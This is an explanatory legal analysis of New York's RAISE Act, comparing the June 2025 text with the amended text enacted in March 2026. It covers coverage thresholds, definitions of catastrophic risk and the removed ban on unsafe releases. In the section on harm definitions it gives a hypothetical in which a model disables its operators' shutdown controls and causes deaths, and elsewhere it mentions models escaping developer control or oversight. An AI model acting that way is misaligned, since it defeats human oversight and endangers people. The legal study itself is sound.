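# How the Chapter Amendments Agreed in December 2025 Changed New York's RAISE Act

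## The two versions of the law and how one replaced the other

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, addresses the risk of disaster from the most powerful artificial intelligence systems, which it calls "frontier models". Such a model might, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or commit a serious crime with no person directing it. Companies that build frontier models must publish how they guard against these dangers and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. The attorney general can sue companies that fail to do so. In the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, a frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the law does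 not cover businesses that only use such models or build products on top of them.

The RAISE Act has had two versions. The Legislature passed the first (the "June text") in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it. The rewrite (the "amended text") became law in March 2026.

In New York, a follow-up bill that changes a law the governor has agreed to sign is called a chapter amendment. A signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's laws, and *What is a chapter amendment in New York*, from willstrustsestates.info, explains that only another act of both houses and the governor can then change its wording. In the usual bargain, the governor signs the original bill and legislative leaders introduce a second one with the changes she wants. Those changes can range from technical adjustments to what MultiState's *New York Finalizes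 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) calls "significant dilutions". The watchdog group Reinvent Albany, in *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), knew of no chapter amendment that had been stopped or vetoed, which helps explain why lawyers treated the RAISE amendments as settled months before they became law.

New York modeled the rewrite on California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a short report with each new model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish, and follow, a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers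 must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or injury. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 also protects employees who report safety concerns, which neither version of the New York law does.

### From passage to Chapter 96

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025. The bill did not reach the governor until December, according to Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, and she had until the end of the year to act on it. On 11 December, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that she had responded with a redline, a copy of the bill marked to show deletions and insertions, which replaced the June text with wording almost identical to SB 53. Two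 people who had read the redline described it the same way to Lapowsky in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*.

According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Hochul at first treated the redline as her best offer, and the legislators would not accept it. The two sides eventually agreed to keep California's wording as the base and add back a few stronger terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

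Hochul signed on Friday 19 December. What she signed was the June text, unaltered, which became Chapter 699 of the Laws of 2025, as the *2025 End of Session Report* records. The official record of the deal was her approval memorandum, the note in which a governor explains a signature. It objects that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" and announces an agreement with the Legislature on "certain clarifications". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the list:

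- Developers would publish AI frameworks with standardized criteria.
- They would report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one had occurred.
- A developer reporting on a model that an unaffiliated third party had modified could describe the limits of its own knowledge.
- A new office would receive the reports.

The deal went beyond "clarifications." It also lowered the penalties, introduced a new revenue test and ended the ban on unsafe releases, none of which appear in the list. The list also does not match the amended text exactly. The provision about models modified by third parties is missing from the reporting section as enacted, which provides only that a developer may file an amended report if it learns more. The 72-hour clock is somewhat stricter than the memorandum suggests, because it also starts when a developer has good reason to believe that an incident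 has occurred.

The Legislature could not take up the rewrite until it returned in January. The Assembly bill, A9449, appeared on 6 January 2026, the day before the session opened, and its Senate companion, S8828, followed on 8 January. Some summaries give the first date and some the second. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists the later steps. The Senate passed S8828 on 28 January. The Assembly substituted it for A9449 on 25 February and passed it on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March as Chapter 96 of the Laws of 2026.

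The two sides therefore agreed on the amendments in 2025 but enacted them in 2026, and for the first 18 days after the December signing the public could not read the text of the amendments. Law firms still wrote to their clients about the law. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* said that it relied on the signed bill and the governor's announcement, pending a final text. Other articles mixed the two versions without saying so. One in the National Law Review combined the June text's test of $100 million in computing costs with the amended text's test of $500 million in revenue, although no version that passed contained both.

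The first alert from Davis Wright Tremaine drew on three texts. It took its coverage test from the June text, and its penalties and new state office from the December deal. It also listed a yearly independent audit, a requirement that appears in an earlier print of the bill on the New York State Senate's website but that the sponsors dropped before the June vote. The firm later added a note at the top of the page about the coming rewrite. Commentary from that winter is still easy to find, and the quickest way to tell which text it describes is to check whether the financial test for coverage uses computing costs, as in the June text, or company revenue, as in the amended one.

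### Repeal and replacement

New York bills normally show edits in place, with old words in brackets and new words underlined. S8828 does this only for the line that sets the effective date. In the New York State Senate's text of the bill, section 2 makes the other changes by repealing article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the June text had created, and adding a new article 44-B with the same name.

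The June text survives only where the new article repeats it. S8828 does not mark what it removes, so readers have to compare the two texts to find the deletions. For example, the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk disappears because the new article does not contain it.

The amended text keeps some of the original wording. Both versions cover a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York, and both rule out lawsuits by private individuals. Both also exempt academic research at accredited colleges and universities, though the amended text limits this exemption to institutions in New York. The clause that preserves duties under other laws is nearly identical in the two versions.

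Because the two articles share a number, the same citation can refer to different provisions. The June text runs from section 1420 to 1425, and the amended text from 1420 to 1429. Section 1422 sets the penalties in the June text but governs incident reporting in the amended text. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), an online copy of the code, still carries the June text, in which section 1424 is the rule on geographic scope. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) carries the amended text, in which that section is the clause on duties under other laws.

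S8828 keeps only the 2025 act's short title and the clause that sets its effective date. The new article takes its starting date from that clause.

### The effective date

The last line of the June text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), puts the law into effect "on the ninetieth day after it shall have become a law". Counted from 19 December 2025, that day was 19 March 2026. S8828 changes the date to 1 January 2027, but it was signed after the original date had passed. The Assembly passed the bill on 11 March, but the Legislature did not deliver it to the governor until 20 March, and she signed it a week later.

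On the wording of the two acts, the June text was nominally in force for eight days, from 19 March until the signing on 27 March, because no enacted law had yet moved its effective date. Section 5 of S8828 makes the change of date effective "immediately" and does not make it retroactive. On paper, a company that released a frontier model during those eight days would have needed to publish a safety protocol first, and the ban on unsafe releases would have applied to it.

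The date seems to have meant little in practice. Only the attorney general could have brought a case. While S8828 was still in committee, Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, said in the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that he did not think anybody in state government was "treating that date as real". He called the signed version an "interstitial placeholder" for the text the two sides had agreed on.

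It is less clear whether the June text stayed in force after 27 March. Section 5 of S8828 delays both the repeal of the old article and the start of the new one until the 2025 act "takes effect", which the amended clause sets at 1 January 2027. The natural reading is that the June text ceased to be in force on 27 March and will be repealed on the day it was due to take effect again. On a stricter reading, one could argue that only repeal ends a law that has already started, so the Legislature cannot suspend it by rewriting its starting date. The June text, with its release ban and its penalties of up to $30 million, would then have been in force since 19 March 2026 and would remain so until 1 January 2027.

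The state's presentation of the code favors the first reading. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), in its revision of 3 April, prints only the new article, with a note that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The compilers would probably have printed the old article as well if they had thought it was still in force. Public.Law found the entry for section 1424 unchanged on 10 November 2026. However, a note in an online code is not a ruling, and the two acts do not settle the point.

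The amended text takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and the law firm Davis Polk both state. Developers will by then have spent a full year under SB 53. Other secondary sources are unreliable on the date. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* records that the law entered into force on 19 March 2026 "with a grace period", then describes the duties in the amended text, which was not law on that day. Neither the original nor the amended act provides for a grace period. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027, which appears in neither act.

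### The main changes

| Part of the law | June text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing for such models | All that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models derived from one | Over 10^26 operations, with no cost test |
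| Measure of disaster | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Unsafe models | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| Safety documents | A safety and security protocol | A frontier AI framework (large companies only) and a report with each new model |
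| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division | Within 72 hours, to a new state office; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court orders | Attorney general may seek them | Not mentioned |
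| Administration | No dedicated office | An office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, keeps a register and charges fees |
| Effective date | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

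## Which companies, models and harms the law covers

In both versions of the RAISE Act, coverage depends first on the models a company has trained and then on its finances. Both start with computing power because, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains, most progress in AI has come from putting more resources into training. Frontier models are generally the ones that took the most computing power to train.

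### The June text: computing and cost

Under the June text printed by the New York State Senate, a model counts as a frontier model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had the same thresholds.

The cost figure covers only the final training run, not experiments, failed runs, salaries or data. The developer prices that run at the average published rate for renting cloud computing in the United States when training began, even if it owns its chips or negotiated a discount. The developer makes the estimate itself, and the estimate only has to be reasonable.

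A cheaper model can also qualify through "knowledge distillation", which is using a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The distilled model does not need a minimum number of operations, but its computing must cost more than $5 million. The original must have passed both the computing test and the cost test, so a model distilled from one that qualified only through distillation does not qualify. The definition covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples.

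A company becomes a large developer once it has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. Training a single full-size frontier model is enough to pass the spending threshold, since each one costs more than $100 million. But a company that only distills could train a dozen distilled models at $6 million each and still fall short, having spent $72 million.

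Under the June text, a large developer has every duty in the act and everyone else has none. If a developer transfers all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer becomes the large developer and takes on those duties. The amended text has no such rule, and a company that buys a finished model but trains nothing does not meet the amended definition of a frontier developer.

Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the June test required spending more than $5 million on a single model and more than $100 million in total. This does not match the bill the Legislature passed.

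### The amended text: computing and revenue

The amended text drops the cost condition and the distillation route. It keeps the computing threshold, but the New York State Senate's text of S8828 applies it only to "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. These definitions match those in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) of SB 53 almost word for word.

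Dropping the cost condition widens the law, which now covers general-purpose models above the computing threshold regardless of cost. Limiting it to "foundation" models narrows it. The June text applies to any "artificial intelligence model" of sufficient size and cost, but a specialized system, such as one trained only on biological sequences, might not be general enough to be a foundation model. The amended law may therefore exclude large specialized models, and neither version covers small ones. In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so.

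The amended text is clearer about which operations count toward the threshold. The June text refers only to the operations used to train the model. The amended text counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would do so alone. For this reason, Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

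Whether the law covers a company that modifies someone else's model depends on whose computing counts. If a company downloads a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it lightly, the result is still a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, which suggests that the company's own share must exceed 10^26. On that reading, light modification creates no duties. This is not certain, because the computing total includes the original training run and the definition does not specify who must have carried it out. The new state office could settle this by rule.

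The amended text also covers companies earlier. The June text applies only once a company has trained a frontier model, so it doesn't cover a newcomer in the middle of its first large run. Under the amended text, a developer that has begun such a run is already a frontier developer, so it must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. Coverage at that stage depends on how much computing the company intends to use, which outsiders would find hard to establish. A company might also argue that it need not report an incident involving a half-trained model, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The better reading is that the law covers the model from the start of training, because a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

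Revenue now determines how many duties a company has. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York took this threshold from California's SB 53. California's legislators had first set it at $100 million and raised it in September 2025 to meet objections from the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

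The definition does not require the revenue to come from AI or from New York. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner, so the revenue of a whole conglomerate counts for a laboratory inside it. The revenue of an investor without control does not count, regardless of how much it has invested.

Because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a fast-growing company can pass $500 million months before the heavier duties apply to it. A company that earns $100 million in 2027 and $900 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, even if it passed $500 million in the spring of 2028. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, the day after the relevant revenue year ends. A company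 close to the threshold will therefore have to estimate its 2026 revenue before its accounts are final.

### Two tiers of duties

The amended text divides developers into two tiers where the June text had a single class. Davis Wright Tremaine sorts the duties along these lines:

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Report with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
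| Truthful statements | About catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also about whether the developer follows its own framework |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| Frontier AI framework | None | Must publish one and follow it |
| Risks from internal use of models | None | Summaries to the state every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Registration and fees | None | Must register and pay a share of the office's costs |

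New York took this design from California's SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the design places stricter duties on better-resourced companies while holding every developer of a frontier model to a baseline. That baseline is thin, since the basic report gives the release date, the supported languages and similar facts, but need not describe any danger the model poses. And the attorney general can seek penalties only from large frontier developers.

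### Three companies under both tests

The companies in these examples are hypothetical and their figures are illustrations.

A hypothetical laboratory has raised $3 billion from investors but earns $40 million a year. It trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of $250 million. Under the June text, it is a large developer subject to every duty in the act. Under the amended text, it is a frontier developer in the lower tier. It must publish the basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a frontier AI framework and does not have to send the state risk summaries or register. The laboratory would move to the upper tier if a company with more than $500 million in revenue took control of it.

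Many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars in venture capital while earning little or nothing, as City & State New York noted when it listed the computing-cost test among the sponsors' main losses in the final deal.

If a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations and $6 million of computing to train a small model on the output of someone else's frontier model, a technique called distillation, the June text counts the small model as a frontier model too. Lapowsky reported that the distillation clause was meant to keep companies such as China's DeepSeek, which reportedly used this technique, under New York's rules. "They just let China off the hook," one source said when the governor's redline removed the clause.

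The wording of the June text only partly supports that complaint. That text also required a company to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company with one $6 million model would have been covered only if it had spent more than $94 million on training others. The amended text does not cover the company whatever its revenue, because 5 × 10^24 operations is a twentieth of the threshold.

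The deletion has more effect on companies that were already large developers. Suppose such a company distills its best model into a cheaper version. If the computing for that version costs more than $5 million, the June text treats it as a frontier model, and the company needs a safety protocol in place before releasing it. Under the amended text, the cheaper version counts as a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

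**A large model that becomes cheap to train.** Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour, and rents for $2 an hour. A company wants to train a model with just over 10^26 operations. The cost is:

- 10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69.4 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million × $2 ≈ $139 million

A newer chip then works twice as fast and rents for $2.50 an hour:

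- 10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours
- 34.7 million × $2.50 ≈ $87 million

The June text applies to the company if it uses the older chip but not if it uses the newer one, even though the model is the same size and may well be more capable with the newer chip. The amended text applies in both cases, and the company's revenue determines its tier.

Once 10^18 operations cost less than one dollar, the cost condition becomes stricter than the computing threshold, and the minimum size of model that the June text covers rises as the price falls. At 50 cents, a model needs 2 × 10^26 operations before its training costs $100 million. Under a fixed computing threshold, by contrast, more models and developers come within the law as computing improves, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep."

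### Capability, revenue and the match with California

The main objection to the revenue test is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's sales. Thieves can steal a model from a laboratory with no customers, and a model can escape its developer's control before it has earned anything. The test also fits poorly with its stated purpose. SB 53 requires a yearly review of its coverage definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* states that the upper tier should apply to "well-resourced frontier developers". A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank fits that description even if it has no revenue.

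An opposing argument is that the law should spare small firms. One of the legislative findings in California's SB 53 calls for tracking the frontier of research while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Another finding, however, says that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. New York copied many of California's findings, but the bill printed by the New York State Senate (2026) contains neither of these.

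At the prices in the example above, the small-firm argument is weak, because a company that can spend $87 million or more on one training run is not small in any ordinary sense. Gluck (2026) also notes, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, that neither state's law applies to small developers. The argument will become stronger as computing gets cheaper and companies with modest budgets can afford 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold will therefore help small companies more in the future than it does now. In the meantime, it reduces the burden on well-funded laboratories that don't yet have much revenue.

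Revenue has practical advantages. The California Department of Technology must favor simple definitions that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can check. A company usually knows its previous year's revenue before training starts, and listed companies publish theirs. The cost figure in the June text depends on the developer's own estimate of a run that outsiders cannot see. But both versions also rely on the number of operations, which is just as hard for outsiders to check.

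The case for matching California is stronger. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes how the two bills diverged in scope, structure and enforcement as they moved through the legislatures, which raised concerns about conflicting compliance demands. If both states use the same tests, a developer only has to work out its status once. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, Morrison Foerster expects the change to ease compliance for companies that operate in several states. Common definitions are even more useful now that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

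New York could have adopted SB 53's definitions and still covered low-revenue laboratories by adding a spending threshold to the upper tier, so that a company qualified by exceeding either the revenue threshold or the spending threshold. The addition would not have affected companies already above the revenue threshold. A 2026 proposal has since revived the idea of a spending test, set at $1 billion.

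The match with California's definitions may also be temporary. California's first review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027, the day New York's amended text takes effect. If California's legislature then changes its thresholds, New York's will stay the same until its own legislature changes them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives two reasons to expect such changes: more efficient training may reduce the computing needed to build a dangerous model, and computing alone may stop being a good measure of danger. The European Union's default threshold for models with systemic risk is already 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's. Its regulator can also consider other evidence, such as a model's tested abilities and its number of users.

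### From critical harm to catastrophic risk

The amended text also replaces "critical harm," the June text's term for a disaster, with "catastrophic risk," a "foreseeable and material" chance of one. The definition determines what companies must assess and disclose and, in the June text, which releases the law forbids. Some of the changes widen the definition and others narrow it.

| Element | Critical harm (June text) | Catastrophic risk (amended text) | Effect |
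|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | 100 or more | More than 50 | Wider |
| Financial damage | At least $1 billion, to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion, to property; lost share value does not count | Narrower |
| Number of incidents | No limit stated | One | Narrower |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one | Mixed |
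| Acts without meaningful human involvement | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft | Mostly narrower |
| Evading the control of developer or user | Not a separate route | A separate route | Wider |
| Harm that passes through another person's actions | Counts only on three conditions | No special conditions | Wider |
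| Exclusions | None listed | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm in combination with other software | Narrower |

An incident that kills 60 people meets the amended casualty threshold but not the June one. A lower figure brings more events within the law, although Gluck (2025) called California's figure of 50 the "higher" threshold in an earlier edition of the comparison chart. But the amended text also requires the casualties to come from a single incident, which narrows the law's coverage. If a model helped many unconnected criminals kill a few people each, the June text, at least as worded, would allow the deaths to be added together, while under the amended text each attack would probably count separately. Neither the amended text nor SB 53 defines an incident, so it is unclear how to treat a long campaign of fraud or hacking by one system.

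**Weapons.** The June text requires that a developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The amended text requires that the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to it and that the model gives expert-level help. The earlier chart calls the expert-level standard a lower bar than the June wording, while the 2026 edition calls it "a relatively high standard". Both are partly right. The causal link is easier to show, because a model can contribute to an attack that would have happened anyway. But elementary help no longer counts, even if a novice could not have managed without it.

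DLA Piper (2025) points out that the California wording shortens the list of crimes. For example, it drops arson and reckless killing that falls short of murder, unless the facts also fit one of the remaining categories. The new wording also adds cyberattacks by name, but the June text would already have covered many of them because New York's penal law makes intentional computer tampering a crime. The addition mainly extends coverage to attacks that do not fit a New York offense.

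The amendments add a model's evasion of its user's control as a route to critical harm. The June text requires developers to test whether a model could evade control, but a disaster counts as critical harm only if it involves a weapon or conduct that would be a crime. Suppose a model running an industrial plant disables the operators' means of shutting it down, and an explosion then kills 60 people. Prosecutors might struggle to match the model's conduct to a crime, because crimes generally require a state of mind. Under the amended text, the deaths count as critical harm if the model evaded its user's control and the developer's activity materially contributed to them.

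**Causation through other people.** Most of the feared disasters involve a criminal who uses a model. The June text attributes the resulting harm to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the criminal's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The last condition could excuse a developer when no known safeguard would have worked. As Gluck notes, the amended text removes these limits. It requires only that the risk be foreseeable and material and that the developer's activity would materially contribute to the harm. This widens the definition considerably, but it has less practical effect than it would have had in the June text, because the amended text doesn't ban unsafe releases and uses the definition mainly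 to decide what developers must disclose and report.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model provides if the public can find it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot claim the exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion fits the advice of the expert group that Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. That group recommended looking at "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what search engines and other existing technologies already make possible. The exclusion will be hard to apply when a model assembles scattered public facts into a usable plan. The committee's analysis describes that kind of synthesis as the new danger, which suggests that the exclusion should not apply to it.

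The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation would not count even if it killed many people. Harm from a model combined with other software is excluded too, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. California's legislators added exclusions of this kind late in their bill's passage, while narrowing it to meet opposition, and New York adopted them unchanged.

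**Loss of equity.** A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million of equipment and data and the victim's market value falls by $5 billion, only the $200 million counts. The June text used the broader phrase "rights in money or property", so one could have argued for counting the $5 billion. Direct theft of money should still count, because the amended text defines property to include intangible property.

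### Exemptions and territorial reach

The June text excludes accredited colleges and universities only from the definition of "large developer", and only to the extent that they are doing academic research. The amended text exempts them from the whole article, but limits the exemption to institutions in New York and to research on AI models. SB 53 has no comparable exemption.

A private university in another state might have more than $500 million in revenue from tuition, grants and hospitals. If it trained a frontier model and made it available in New York, it would be a large frontier developer with the full set of duties. A New York university doing the same research would have none, because the exemption is restricted to New York. Public universities in other states might not be covered, because the amended text defines a "person" by listing private bodies and "any other nongovernmental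 organization". These cases are mostly theoretical for now. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observes that academic institutions lack the computing power to do research on the scale of the large developers.

The amended text adds an exemption for Empire AI and its associated institute. Empire AI, which the June text did not mention, is a New York consortium of public and private institutions that carries out AI research. The exemption does not depend on the kind of work they do, so as worded, it would cover a frontier model that Empire AI trained for a purpose other than academic research.

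The amendments did not change the law's territorial limit. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. Training a model partly in the state is enough, and use by employees in a New York office would probably count as operating there. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary is narrower, describing the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York.

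SB 53 contains no such limit, and commentators differ on whether it applies outside California. Morrison Foerster thinks that it may, and Gluck says that its supporters presented it that way. But Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state.

New York's limit excludes few models that the public can use, since a general-purpose model offered online across the United States will have users in New York. It matters more for models that a developer uses only internally. If a company trains a model in California and only its staff there use it, the New York law does not apply to that model, even if the company is registered in New York because of its other products. The company would then not have to include the model in its quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

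## The deleted ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk

The amendments removed two rules that relied on the June text's definition of critical harm. Both were in section 1421 of the bill printed by the New York State Senate. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also could not deploy the model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm".

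The safeguards duty concerned the developer's precautions before deployment. If no precaution could bring the risk down to a reasonable level, the ban required the developer to hold the model back. The ban probably continued to apply after launch, because a developer keeps making a model available for as long as it stays online. If evidence of a serious danger emerged six months after release, the developer would have had to reduce the danger or withdraw the model.

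California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing or using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 53 has no such rule, and the RAISE Act's sponsors did not get the ban restored in the December negotiations.

### How a court would have judged the risk

The June text does not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards". Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, defended this choice in *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The interview was about an earlier draft with the same ban. He said the bill relied on the "reasonable person" standard, which courts already use in many areas of law where legislators cannot list every precaution in advance.

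In negligence law, that standard mostly involves weighing the danger against the burden of avoiding it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions. New York's highest court names similar factors in *Galindo v Town of Clarkstown*, a case about a landowner's duty of care. A judge applying the June text would probably have started from these factors.

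The judge Learned Hand famously put these factors into a formula. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, sets it out before criticizing it: a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L. B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of injury and L the size of the injury. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1-in-2,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage:

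- The expected harm is $10 billion ÷ 2,000 = $5 million.
- A better filter costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000, which lowers the expected harm to $1 million. The filter prevents $4 million of expected harm for $2 million, so it is unreasonable to leave it out.
- Another year of testing costs $50 million and could prevent at most the remaining $1 million. The developer may skip it.

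Holding a model back, as the ban could require, is also a precaution. Its burden includes the developer's lost revenue and, arguably, the benefits that users would miss. Nothing in the June text indicates whether a court should count those benefits.

The formula also requires a probability that nobody knows. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores, pointed out that a 1-in-100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people amounts to 100 expected deaths, and that nobody can estimate a model's risk that precisely. A court would probably have relied instead on evidence it could assess, such as the developer's test results, the promises in its safety protocol and its competitors' practices.

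The developer would have judged the risk first, before release, and would not have needed anyone's permission to release the model. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) describes the ban as applying to a model that "the developer determines" would create an unreasonable risk. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* also ties the ban to the company's own tests. The ban would usually have worked that way in practice, but its wording was stricter. The ban applied whenever deployment would create the risk, so a developer that tested badly, or not at all, could still have broken it.

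If the attorney general had disagreed with the developer, she could have demanded the full safety protocol and sued, even if nobody had been hurt. A judge would then have decided, looking at what was foreseeable when the developer deployed the model. Gluck calls the ban "strict liability", which normally means liability regardless of how careful the defendant was. That label does not fit a test of reasonableness, although the attorney general would not have had to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

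### Misuse by other people

The June text's rule on intervening human actors also narrowed the ban. It set three conditions for attributing harm caused by someone else to the developer, so misuse could not make a release unlawful if it was unforeseeable or if no reasonable measure could have prevented or reduced it.

If a terrorist group got past strong safeguards with a method no researcher had thought of, the attack would probably not have been a foreseeable consequence of the release, so the ban would not have applied. The ban's conditions would have been much easier to meet if the developer's testers had found the method and the developer had released the model without fixing the problem.

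The rule is written for harm that has already happened, but under the ban a court would have had to apply the conditions to misuse that nobody had yet committed. This would have been hardest for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The wording supports two opposing arguments about them. The developer could argue that no reasonable measure stops strangers from removing the safeguards, and the attorney general could reply that keeping the model private was itself a reasonable security measure.

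### Internal use as deployment

Under the June text, a developer deployed a model by using it or by making it foreseeably available to others. The definition made exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law. Under the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

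Suppose a company keeps its best model private and uses it to write and run software on the company's own systems. Under the June text, this use counts as deployment, so the company needs a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before it starts, and it must not start if the risk is unreasonable. The same use is not deployment under the amended text.

Using a private model to help build its successor probably counted as deployment too. The June text's exception for evaluation extended to "other frontier models", but the exception for training and development mentioned only "the frontier model" itself. Bores said in the interview that the bill covered internal deployments because he thought more of the risk was now coming from them.

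The amended text regulates developers' internal use of their models through disclosure. A large frontier developer must send the state regular summaries and describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

### What replaced the two rules

A large frontier developer's framework must now describe how the company reviews risk assessments and the adequacy of its mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must also follow the framework and summarize those assessments with each new model.

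None of these duties sets a maximum level of risk. The company chooses the threshold and decides what happens when a model crosses it. The idea of a general duty of care remains only in the bill's findings, which explain the law's purpose but do not bind companies. They state that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

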